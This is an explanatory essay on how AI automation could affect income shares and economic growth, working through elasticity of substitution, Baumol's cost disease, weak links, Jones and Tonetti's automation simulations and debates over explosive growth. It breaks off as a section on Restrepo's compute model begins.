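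The net gain of about 1% can be consistent with Jones and Tonetti's finding that most of the growth in TFP since 1950 depended on automation, because the two results measure different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo count the saving from moving a task from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms switch when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing, and the gain comes later because machines improve faster than people. If Jones and Tonetti are right, many technologies are only so-so when firms first adopt them.

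### Owners who keep prices high

AI's owners can earn a large share even when AI costs little to run, if they can charge much more than that. Suppose AI could do the office work in the delivery economy for $5 per delivery, but a single company owns it and charges $49. Each delivery then costs $99. Customers save 1%, and the AI company collects 49% of all spending, most of it profit.

The effect on output depends on what work the clerks find next. If they all find other work of the same value, the economy produces as much as it would with cheap AI, and the high price only determines who receives the extra income. But deliveries are hardly any cheaper, so customers have little reason to order more, and delivery firms have little reason to hire the clerks as drivers. New jobs have to come from whatever the AI company's owners buy or invest in. If the clerks end up in work worth much less, income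 moves to the AI company while output barely rises. The high price also rules out every use of AI worth less than $49, even though the company could supply the AI for $5.

Over a longer period, market power could also slow invention. Aghion and Bunel argue that Google, Amazon and other large technology firms raised productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, then came to control entire sectors and discouraged new firms from entering. A few large companies already dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI. The comparison is only suggestive, since economists also blame the slowdown in productivity growth after 2005 on poor measurement and on digital inventions that mostly improved entertainment.

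### Whether competition would end thin savings and high prices

Thin savings could easily last a decade, but they are unlikely to last a century. Suppose that AI starts out 10% cheaper than people. If its cost then falls by 22% a year relative to wages, the rate Aghion and Bunel use for computing, the saving reaches 90% in nine years. If the cost falls by only 2% a year, that takes 109 years. The saving would stay below 20% for a century only if AI's cost fell by no more than about 0.1% a year relative to wages. Expensive energy or scarce materials for robots might hold costs up like this, but nothing in the history of computing resembles it. Firms could also keep automating new tasks, each at a thin saving at first. That would hold down the average saving for a while, but the tasks automated earlier would keep getting cheaper.

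High prices could last longer because they don't depend on AI being expensive to run, but something would have to keep competitors out. A company that charges $49 for a service that costs it $5 gives others a strong reason to offer the same service for $40, and the steep fall in AI prices so far suggests that developers compete hard. Patents usually expire after twenty years, so keeping a markup until 2122 would require a more durable barrier, such as control of the best chips and the energy to run them, or laws that restrict who may operate advanced AI.

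The price of AI work could also stay close to human wages without any monopoly if computing power were scarce. Each computer that did a clerk's work would earn its owner far more than it cost to build and run. Investors would therefore build more computers, and the price would fall once supply caught up with demand.

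## Why very cheap AI work may earn a small share of income

Competition would probably make AI work very cheap eventually. AI's owners would then earn less on each piece of work but sell more, and their share of income would depend on which change is larger. If the price falls by half and customers buy three times as much, income from AI rises by half. If they buy only 20% more, it falls by 40%.

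### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one kind of work, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1%. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, and firms then use 0.5% more of it per hour of human work, σ is 0.5. Firms need the two in fixed proportions when σ is zero, as with the office work and driving in a parcel delivery. If σ is infinite, either can replace the other, as with bread from a bakery run by robots and bread from one run by people.

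The usual production formula assumes that σ is the same at all prices. If *A* is the quantity of AI work, *H* the quantity of human work and *Y* total output, then:

*Y*^((σ−1)/σ) = *a* × *A*^((σ−1)/σ) + *b* × *H*^((σ−1)/σ)

The constants *a* and *b* reflect how important each kind of work is. In a competitive market, each kind earns its own term's fraction of the total:

AI's share of income = *a* × (*A* ÷ *Y*)^((σ−1)/σ)

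The same relation is easier to interpret in terms of prices:

AI's income ÷ human income = constant × (price of AI work ÷ price of human work)^(1−σ)

If σ is below one, the exponent 1 − σ is positive, so AI's income falls relative to people's when AI gets cheaper. If σ is one, the exponent is zero and prices don't affect shares. If σ is above one, the exponent is negative and AI's share rises when AI gets cheaper.

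Suppose that AI and people each earn half of all income, and that AI work then becomes 99% cheaper relative to human work. (At the rate Korinek and McKelvey estimate for AI answers, a fall of that size takes less than two years.)

| σ | AI's share of income afterwards | Output from the same resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 4% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times |
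| 1.5 | 91% | 30 times |
| 2 | 99% | 50 times |

A larger AI share comes with a larger gain in output in every row. When AI work is very cheap, its owners can earn most of the income only if it is a good substitute for human work, and in that case output rises enormously.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained why industries that improve quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. In a hypothetical town, 50 people make televisions and 50 cut hair, and σ between the two products is 0.5. The television makers become ten times as productive, while a haircut takes as long as before. Barbers must still earn as much as television makers, or nobody would cut hair, so the price of a television, measured in haircuts, falls to a tenth of what it was.

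People buy more televisions, but not ten times as many for each haircut. The town ends up with 24 television makers, who produce 4.8 times as many sets as the original 50, and 76 barbers. Televisions' share of spending falls from 50% to 24%, so the next improvement in making them will matter less than the last. Haircuts have become ten times as expensive relative to televisions, although barbers work as they did before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

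*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the idea to AI. Farming and manufacturing became much more productive and their share of GDP fell, while many services improved slowly and their share rose. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on essential work that nobody knows how to improve.

Equipment and buildings are a real example of such a pair. Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, finds that buildings and other structures in rich countries have become more expensive as equipment has become cheaper. Roughly half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 came from falling productivity in construction. An AI company would still have to pay for the building that houses its chips, even if the chips were free.

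### Unlimited output from some tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks that limit total output no matter how much the other tasks improve. Jones gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

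Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. Let *s* be the share of income those tasks earn at the start. In the production formula, they contribute a fraction *s* of the right-hand side, and all other tasks contribute 1 − *s*. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for the automated tasks shrinks to zero as their output grows without limit. Only the other tasks' term remains:

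(new *Y*)^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − *s*) × (old *Y*)^((σ−1)/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the gain in output:

new *Y* ÷ old *Y* = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent σ/(1−σ) is one, and the formula works like calculating the average speed of a trip. If a flight takes a third of the door-to-door time, and the taxi and airport queue take as long as before, an instant flight would cut the trip to two thirds of its original time, making it 1.5 times as fast.

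| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| 95% of all tasks, equally weighted | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti define cognitive work as anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour's income is about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that cognitive work earns half of it. They give the gain in output at a σ of 0.3 as 18%, though their formula gives 19%. The economics blog Conversable Economist also reports 19%, but attributes it to automating half of all inputs, which would raise output by 35%.

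In the last row, people still do 5% of tasks, such as looking after someone with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or teaching a kindergarten class. With a σ of 0.3, output rises 3.6 times, or only 1.3% a year if the rise takes a century. AI does the other 95% of tasks but earns no share of income, because its unlimited supply drives the price of its work to zero. All income goes to people. After that, output per hour can grow only as fast as people get better at their remaining tasks.

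This calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next, which makes a large difference to output per hour. Suppose people did all the tasks at first and spent equal time on each. If everyone moved into the last 5% of tasks and did them equally well, those tasks would have 20 times as much labour, and output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. If the displaced people stopped working, output would rise only 3.6-fold, but hours would fall by 95%, so output per hour would still rise 72-fold. A 72-fold rise over a century is growth of 4.4% a year.

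The real gain would be smaller, because machines already do much of the work. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT compile a list of tasks and judge when machines took over each one. By this count, machines did 81% of the tasks in American business in 2023, and capital received 42% of the income. In their model, raising that share to 95%, with unlimited machine output in those tasks, would multiply output per hour by about 8.5, whether displaced people moved to other tasks or stopped working. Over a century, that is growth of 2.2% a year, plus any gains from people getting better at the remaining tasks.

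Weak links also help explain why automation can raise the pay of people whose work it partly replaces. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, than in 2016. Jones attributes this to the parts of their job other than reading scans. He expects pay to fall in jobs where AI can do everything, such as driving for Uber.

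### Computers' share of income

The history of computing is a partial test, because computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which equations are worth solving, even though a computer can solve a huge set of them almost instantly.

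Jones and Tonetti use official statistics to trace the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. A σ below one would explain why the owners of computing power receive a smaller share of income than they did in 2000, even though firms use far more of it.

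The fall in computers' share of income is surprisingly small, however, if σ is as low as 0.3. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) reports that the price of information technology of a given quality fell by 77% between 1990 and 2001. If prices kept falling at that rate, they fell nearly thirtyfold between 2000 and 2025. With a σ of 0.3 and no new uses for computers, their share of income should have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.4%. It also should not have risen in the late 1990s, when prices were already falling fast.

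Firms probably kept finding new tasks for computers, which raised computers' share of income while falling prices on the old tasks lowered it. The fall in that share since 2000 fits a σ of about 0.9 with no new tasks as well as it fits a lower σ with new tasks, so it is decent evidence that σ is below one but weak evidence that σ is far below one.

On Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines' share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. They estimate that capital's share would have fallen almost to zero if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950. AI's share of income in 2122 may therefore depend on how recently it took over its tasks as well as how many it performs.

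The income share of American software, unlike that of computers, has risen sharply since 2017, according to Bontadini and colleagues. Their measure includes research on software and AI. Most of the increase is in the software industry itself, and the share has grown only modestly in other industries. Part of this difference arises because the national accounts credit payments for rented software to the software industry. Counting them in the industries that rent the software makes the share in those industries rise faster, though the adjustment also includes cloud services unrelated to AI.

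If something gets cheaper and its share still rises, σ could be above one, but firms could also still be adopting the technology, or software companies could have gained power to charge more. AI hardware is clearly still at the adoption stage. Adjusted for quality, Luduvice and Pinheiro's figures show that its price fell by 85% between 2018 and 2024, while the quantity in use grew about 42-fold. The value of the stock at each year's own prices therefore grew roughly sixfold.

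### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody has good data on how easily one task can replace another across the economy. Most researchers instead estimate σ between all capital and all labour. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They argue that this is too high because some results are more likely than others to be published, some studies rely on comparisons between countries, and some leave out the condition that firms add capital until the last unit only just pays for itself. Correcting for these problems lowers their average to 0.3.

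Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measured how much more capital American factories use where labour is expensive. They could do this because wages vary from place to place partly for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as how pleasant the climate is. They found a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 within individual factories, but 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The second range is higher because when wages rise, goods from factories that need little labour become relatively cheaper, and customers buy more of them.

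Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 study by Young that finds a σ of 0.4 to 0.5 in data on American industries. Some economists have found values above one. Piketty's estimates are 1.3 to 1.6, and Karabarbounis and Neiman's is 1.25. Oberfield and Raval think estimates based on national trends are hard to trust, because wages and technology change together.

Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates of capital–labour substitution as upper limits on σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms shift towards the tasks that machines already do and also give machines some tasks that people used to do. The estimates combine both responses, but only the first should count towards σ in the weak-links formula. They therefore choose 0.3, the value they use in their simulations of slow acceleration. Bontadini and colleagues are more cautious. They say that without data on tasks, nobody can separate how easily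 machines replace people within a task from how easily one task replaces another in an estimate.

Small differences in σ have large effects on output. If 95% of tasks became infinitely productive, output would rise 3.6 times with a σ of 0.3, but about 1,100 times with a σ of 0.7, the top of Oberfield and Raval's range. Spread over a century, these increases would amount to growth of 1.3% and 7.2% a year.

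Luduvice and Pinheiro offer one of the few estimates of σ for AI itself. They treat AI as a separate kind of capital and estimate a σ of 0.89 between AI and a combination of skilled labour and equipment. Because data on AI hardware cover so few years, they use spending on computers and related equipment as a proxy. In their model, halving the price of AI raises the quantity in use by 89% and total output by about 1%. The income share of AI's owners falls only from about 1.3% to 1.2%.

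If the value between tasks were also 0.89, the weak-links effect would be much smaller. A 99% fall in AI's price would reduce its income share from 50% to 38%, rather than to 4%, and making all cognitive work infinitely productive would multiply output by 27. But the estimate is based mostly on computers that people operated, and it too may include tasks moving from people to machines.

### Whether AI will behave like earlier machines

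Nearly all the machines in these data needed people to run them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests that AI is becoming more like a digital worker, at least in software engineering. Investors could add digital workers much faster than the human population grows. If a digital accountant can do the whole job, a firm does not need a human one too, and past estimates of how easily capital replaces labour would be far too low.

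However, Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for this. In the model, a machine can completely replace people in any task it can do, and the σ of 0.3 applies only between tasks. For example, a perfect digital accountant can't mend a burst pipe. Digital workers would overcome the weak links only if they, or robots they controlled, could do all the essential tasks.

It is also uncertain which of the remaining tasks are essential. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will still limit growth after 2030 but expects most of them to resemble shortages of energy rather than of human labour. People may still care for dementia patients and play professional sport, but a business empire that builds rockets and robots can expand without either. If energy is the main constraint, growth could be slow and AI's income share small even though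 human work is no longer essential. The owners of energy and land would then receive much of the income.

Firms can also redesign production to use more of what is cheap. A builder who can't automate bricklaying might order wall panels from an automated factory. Coey objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve tasks of every kind, whereas real inventors would have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. When Oberfield and Raval allow technology to respond to wages, they find that σ lies between their original estimate and one. On that evidence, redesign would slow the fall in AI's income share but not reverse it. Strong incentives may also fail to produce improvements. Since the 1990s, construction productivity has fallen even though rising prices meant that anyone who could build more efficiently stood to profit.

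AI may help people with the bottleneck tasks even where it can't replace them. A nurse with a good AI adviser might care for more patients, for example. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement. Coey suggests that people and AI might do these tasks together, so better AI would directly raise human productivity. If people then got better at their tasks by 2% a year, long-run growth could also be 2% without further automation, and people could still earn most of the income.

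Customers may be harder to account for than firms, because they can switch to goods that AI makes. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model:

σ for the whole industry = (1 − χ) × σ within factories + χ × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand measures how readily customers switch between factories' products when prices change, and is above one. χ (chi) measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital. It is zero if they all use the same mix and one if some use only machines and the rest use only people. If σ within factories is 0.4, the elasticity of demand is 3 and χ is 0.08, then σ for the industry is about 0.6, within the range that Oberfield and Raval found. With the same values for the other two, σ for the industry passes one when χ rises above 0.23, and AI's share then grows as AI gets cheaper. Companies run entirely by AI, competing with companies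 that use mostly people, could raise χ well above 0.23.

But customers switch more readily between two accountants than between accountancy and nursing. Once AI companies had taken over all accountancy, further price cuts would make accountancy a smaller part of total spending, as happened with food. AI's income share could therefore rise for decades as AI took over one market after another, then fall as prices dropped in the markets it already had. The share would be large in 2122 only if AI were still taking over expensive work then, if its products replaced nearly everything people now buy from one another, or if something such as scarce chips or a lack of competition kept its prices high.

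## How growth changes when most or all tasks are automated

As long as people still do some essential tasks, even unlimited AI work adds only a limited amount to output. If machines could do every task, that limit would disappear, because firms could expand output by building more machines without needing more people. Until then, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks and how quickly they improve at tasks they have taken over. Jones and Tonetti estimated both rates for American business since 1950, then used them to simulate future growth.

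### Automation and American growth since 1950

In their model, a firm can do any task with people or with machines, and it uses whichever costs less. Productivity rises when machines get better at their tasks, when people get better at theirs, or when something else, such as better organisation, raises the output of both. This gives:

growth of TFP = baseline growth + (capital share × machines' lead)

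Baseline growth is the rate at which people improve at their own tasks, plus gains from sources such as organisation. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

Between 1950 and 2023, TFP in American business grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average. Official statistics don't separate baseline growth from machines' lead over people, so Jones and Tonetti start from output per unit of labour, which grew by 2.3% a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. Automation raises this figure even if nobody gets better at any task, because people whose tasks go to machines can spend their time on the tasks that are left. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, this effect alone adds 1.7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a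 year. That is slightly more than the full 2.3%, so baseline growth was about −0.1% a year. For TFP to grow by 1.2% a year with a capital share of 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The 3.6 points are a minimum if the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms instead first automated tasks that used less labour than average, people could have improved faster than the estimate allows, and machines' lead could have been smaller.

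Official TFP figures already exclude the effect of education, so the baseline can be roughly zero even though workers are much better educated than in 1950. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that, without a computer, a graduate today would write a much better essay than a graduate in 1950.

The estimate of 1.7% comes from ChatGPT's list of tasks and its judgement of when machines took them over. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to do this work, but decided it would take too long. The list for each industry has a hundred or more essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. Every task counts equally. Their published instructions for the car industry tell ChatGPT to consider the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti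 called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

These estimates imply that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of later TFP growth. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and machines' faster improvement adds to growth only in proportion to that share. TFP in 2023 would have been about 12% higher than in 1950, rather than 140%. Losses in single industries are smaller, partly because most of those data start in 1987. Without further automation after that year, carmakers would have lost 57% of their TFP growth up to 2017, shops 50% and computer makers 20%.

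The share of growth "due to automation" depends partly on how the term is defined, because the gain comes after a firm switches to a machine and not from the switch itself. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Nearly all of it does if every company founded since 1900 counts as new, but very little does if a company counts as new only in its first year.

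The results are sensitive to both σ and the automation rate:

| Assumptions | Baseline growth (at most) | Machines' lead (at least) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

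Halving the automation rate removes most of the result. Baseline growth could then account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points, and machines need hardly have improved faster than people. Only a modest change in ChatGPT's answers would halve the rate, by lowering machines' share of tasks in American business in 2023 from 81% to 64%. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which share is right, when even the list of tasks is a matter of judgement.

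The row for a σ of 0.5 is hard to believe for a different reason. A loss of 134% implies that productivity would have fallen without automation, because people and organisations got almost 1% worse every year for seven decades. If σ is 0.5 or more, as some of the estimates for capital and labour suggest, ChatGPT has probably overstated how fast tasks were automated.

### A model in which automation pays for new ideas

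To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines a great deal and people a little. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, output grows, and spending on research grows with it. The model also assumes that ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research.

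Jones and Tonetti can't infer from history what will happen to the last few human tasks, so they simulate three possibilities. The long-run results below assume that machines keep the lead they have had in American business since 1950.

| What happens to human tasks | Capital's share of income in the long run | Growth of income per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks stay human forever | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year |
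| Human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear | About 36% | Rises towards 19% a year |
| Machines eventually do everything | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

If people still do some tasks, these weak links eventually limit growth to the rate at which people get better at them, and all income goes to workers. If machines do everything, nobody earns wages, and output grows as fast as the machines can multiply and improve. Neither case combines a capital share near 100% with slow growth.

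The three paths end differently, but they look the same for about 75 years. When machines keep their historical lead, growth starts at 2% in 2020 and speeds up so gradually that income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti write that growth reaches 2.5% by 2075, though in their charts it seems to get there closer to 2060.

This slow simulation comes close to what the Metaculus forecasters described. The charts appear to show growth of 2.2% in 2040, 2.5% in 2060 and 2.9% in 2080. If growth kept rising in the same pattern, it would average just under 3% a year between 2020 and 2122. By then machines, which here include tractors and conveyor belts as well as AI, would do about 96% of all tasks, even if they took over human tasks no faster than they have since 1950. In the model's middle ending, the machines' owners would still receive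 little more than a third of income.

Jones and Tonetti also run a fast simulation, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks must still be done by people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, a pace the American economy has not come near sustaining since. It is more useful for showing what would follow such a break with the past than for predicting when it would happen.

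Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ (phi). If output rises by 1%, the extra research it pays for eventually raises output per person by a further Φ%. When Φ is below one, each round of gains is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at:

long-run growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

When Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95, which with population growth of 1% a year gives the 19% in the table. The fast simulation has a Φ of 2.06.

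A Φ of 0.95 is so close to one that small errors could change the long-run outcome. The March version of the paper gives the long-run capital share as 36%, but the parameters printed beside it imply 41%, which would raise Φ to about 1.1. One of the numbers is probably a misprint.

Whether Φ is 0.95 or 1.1 makes little difference by 2122, though. Jones and Tonetti derive a rough formula for the number of years until output becomes infinite, 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × current growth). If Φ is 1.1 and growth is 2%, that takes 500 years. At the same growth rate, Φ would have to be about 1.5 for output to become infinite by 2122. Even these dates are probably too early. The formula gives 23 years for the fast simulation, where weak links delay it to almost 40.

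All the figures are preliminary, and some have changed substantially. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points or more and the extra income in 2060 at 19%. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their talk that February, Balsinde reports that full automation would lead to infinite income in roughly two centuries. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% by 2040 instead of 9.6%, while the slow simulation has barely changed, with about 15% extra income in 2060. By July, the σ quoted from the paper on the blog Bayesian Investor was 0.2 instead of 0.3. A lower σ should slow growth, so if the updated fast simulation uses it, other inputs must have changed as well.

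### Why an economy of machines could keep speeding up

At present, investment alone can't sustain growth. A farmer who already has a tractor gains less from a second one. If capital receives 40% of income, doubling all machines and buildings while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about a third. Because output grows more slowly than the stock of machines, investment eventually only replaces the ones that wear out. If machines did every task, doubling them would double output, and investment could sustain growth indefinitely.

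The assumptions in Jones and Tonetti can show how fast growth might be. Their model starts with $40 of output a year for every $100 of capital, investment of 20% of output, and 5% of capital wearing out each year. If the same were true when machines took over the last human task, owners would invest $8 for every $100 of capital and lose $5 to wear, so capital and output would both grow by 3% a year. Better machines would add to this, both directly and by leaving more output to invest. In the table below, 4.1% a year is how fast machines improve at the start of the slow simulation, and 10% is the rate in the fast one.

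| Years after full automation | Growth if machines stop improving | Growth if they improve 4.1% a year | Growth if they improve 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% | 27% |
| 20 | 3% | 17% | 64% |
| 30 | 3% | 27% | 158% |

Growth passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 33 years if machines improve by 4.1% a year, and after 11 years if they improve by 10% a year.

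If machines stop improving, their owners receive all the income while growth stays at 3%, which isn't possible in any of Jones and Tonetti's endings. But this combination would be hard to sustain. After subtracting wear, each $100 of machines would earn $35 a year, compared with about $11 when capital receives 40% of income. People who could earn 35% on their savings would probably invest more than a fifth of output. If they invested half, growth would be 15% a year even if machines didn't improve.

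Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of full automation, similarly conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically and reduce labour's share of income, even if people still did the research. Automating research alone might not be enough. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a much smaller share of a much larger output.

New ideas strengthen the feedback because any number of people can use the same one. A second farm needs its own land and tractor, but a better variety of wheat can grow on every farm. Doubling people, machines and ideas together therefore more than doubles output. Tom Davidson builds on this in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years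 to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped speeding up. If AI could do the work of researchers and everyone else, people could spend the higher output on more AI systems, and the feedback would start again.

Aghion, Jones and Jones stress bottlenecks, but they also accept that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for this in *Explosive growth from AI automation* and also treat it as a real possibility.

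The long historical record is weaker support for explosive growth than it first appears. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and it reaches infinity in 2047. But output figures for most of that period are little better than guesses, and the curve doesn't explain why growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% for 150 years. The argument about population is more persuasive, because it explains why growth sped up, why it stopped speeding up and what might make it speed up again. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

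### Harder ideas and slow adoption

The case for stagnation rests on ideas getting harder to find. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while income per person has grown only at a constant rate. Davidson gives about 75% probability to models in which growth needs an ever-larger number of researchers. As population growth slows, that number will grow more slowly, and so will income.

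This is a good reason to expect slow growth without advanced AI, but it is less of an obstacle once machines can do everything, because the supply of researchers could then grow with the stock of machines. Jones and Tonetti's model already requires eight times as much research for each doubling of ideas, and it still produces explosive growth under full automation. In the economy of machines above, the stock of machines grows by 3% a year without any new ideas, so spending on research grows too. Even if new ideas come slowly, they raise output per machine, which leaves more to invest.

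Growth would stop speeding up if ideas ran out altogether, and the Metaculus forecasters expected people to have invented most basic technologies long before 2122. But machines would be much better than today's by the time they stopped improving, so growth could still be very fast, at a constant rate.

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so any model that predicts infinite output must leave something out. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that political and organisational change can also be a weak link. These limits would eventually end explosive growth, but they don't show that it would end early. World output could grow fiftyfold before energy ran short, or much less.

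Davidson also discusses the objection that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. That objection has become harder to maintain, since Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the output of the American AI sector grew sixfold in two years. But a small sector can grow quickly by taking workers, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole can't do.

Slow adoption is harder to dismiss. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Several completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate already includes such delays, because they asked ChatGPT to consider how many businesses had automated each task, not just whether a suitable machine existed. Machines take over half of the remaining human tasks in about 40 years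 at a rate of 1.7% a year, or in about 16 years at the computer industry's 4.2%.

However, growth could explode even if most firms adopted AI slowly. Suppose 1% of the economy consisted of companies in which machines did everything, including building more machines, and these companies grew by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 2%. They would be as large as the rest after 19 years. To keep growing that fast, they would need their own mines, power stations and chip factories, or suppliers that could expand just as quickly. The human tasks most likely to prevent explosive growth are therefore the ones needed to make machines.

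### Disputes over the model's assumptions

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the newer version of Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. It attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, while Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies that this will happen in the 2040s or later. It also says that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can apply what they learn in one task to another.

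The blog's main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on its own, mostly in software. It predicts that the same trend will extend to physical work, arguing that robots now need ordinary hardware engineering and more training rather than new insights. This prediction is the least certain part of the argument. The blog cites two studies of dexterous robots, far less evidence than there is for AI doing office work.

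According to Bayesian Investor, putting these assumptions into Jones and Tonetti's model should give the blog's own growth forecast. The economy of machines allows a rough check. If machines could do everything by 2030 and then improved by 10% a year, growth would pass 30% in about 2041, very close to the forecast. If they improved by 4.1% a year, it would do so in about 2063. Early robots would therefore not be enough to meet the forecast unless machines of every kind also improved about as fast as computers have, or their owners invested much more than a fifth of output.

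Coey focuses on how Jones and Tonetti's model treats research. The model has only a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. It also fixes the difficulty of finding ideas at a value estimated from human researchers. AI might lower that difficulty by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, or by directing them to more promising experiments.

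An explosion by 2122 would require Φ to rise from 0.95 to roughly 1.5. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, that would happen if each doubling of ideas took a little under four times as much research instead of eight, and nothing else changed. Nobody knows whether AI will make research that much easier, but a change of that size doesn't seem outlandish over a century.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model closer to the one Coey wants. Their model separates software research from research in other fields. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all the software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives more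 weight to bottlenecks within research, which could limit AI's effect on growth.

Jones and Tonetti added the fast simulation in the March version of their paper, less than three weeks after Coey's article, though not necessarily in response to it. They describe the slow and fast simulations as two extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. The fast simulation partly answers the complaint that history is a poor guide to AI, because it lets every machine improve at a rate so far seen only in the computer industry. But both simulations use the same single stock of ideas and the same difficulty of research, so neither tests Coey's objections.

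## When computing power replaces labour as the source of growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode because higher output funds more research, which raises output again. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, leaves out this feedback. He takes the growth of compute as given and works out what happens to output and wages once compute can do every kind of valuable work. In the simplest version, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. An economy run almost entirely by AI could therefore grow by 2% or 30% a year, depending on how fast compute grows.

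### An economy in which compute can do any job

In the model, people and computers can both do each kind of work, and each kind takes a different amount of compute:

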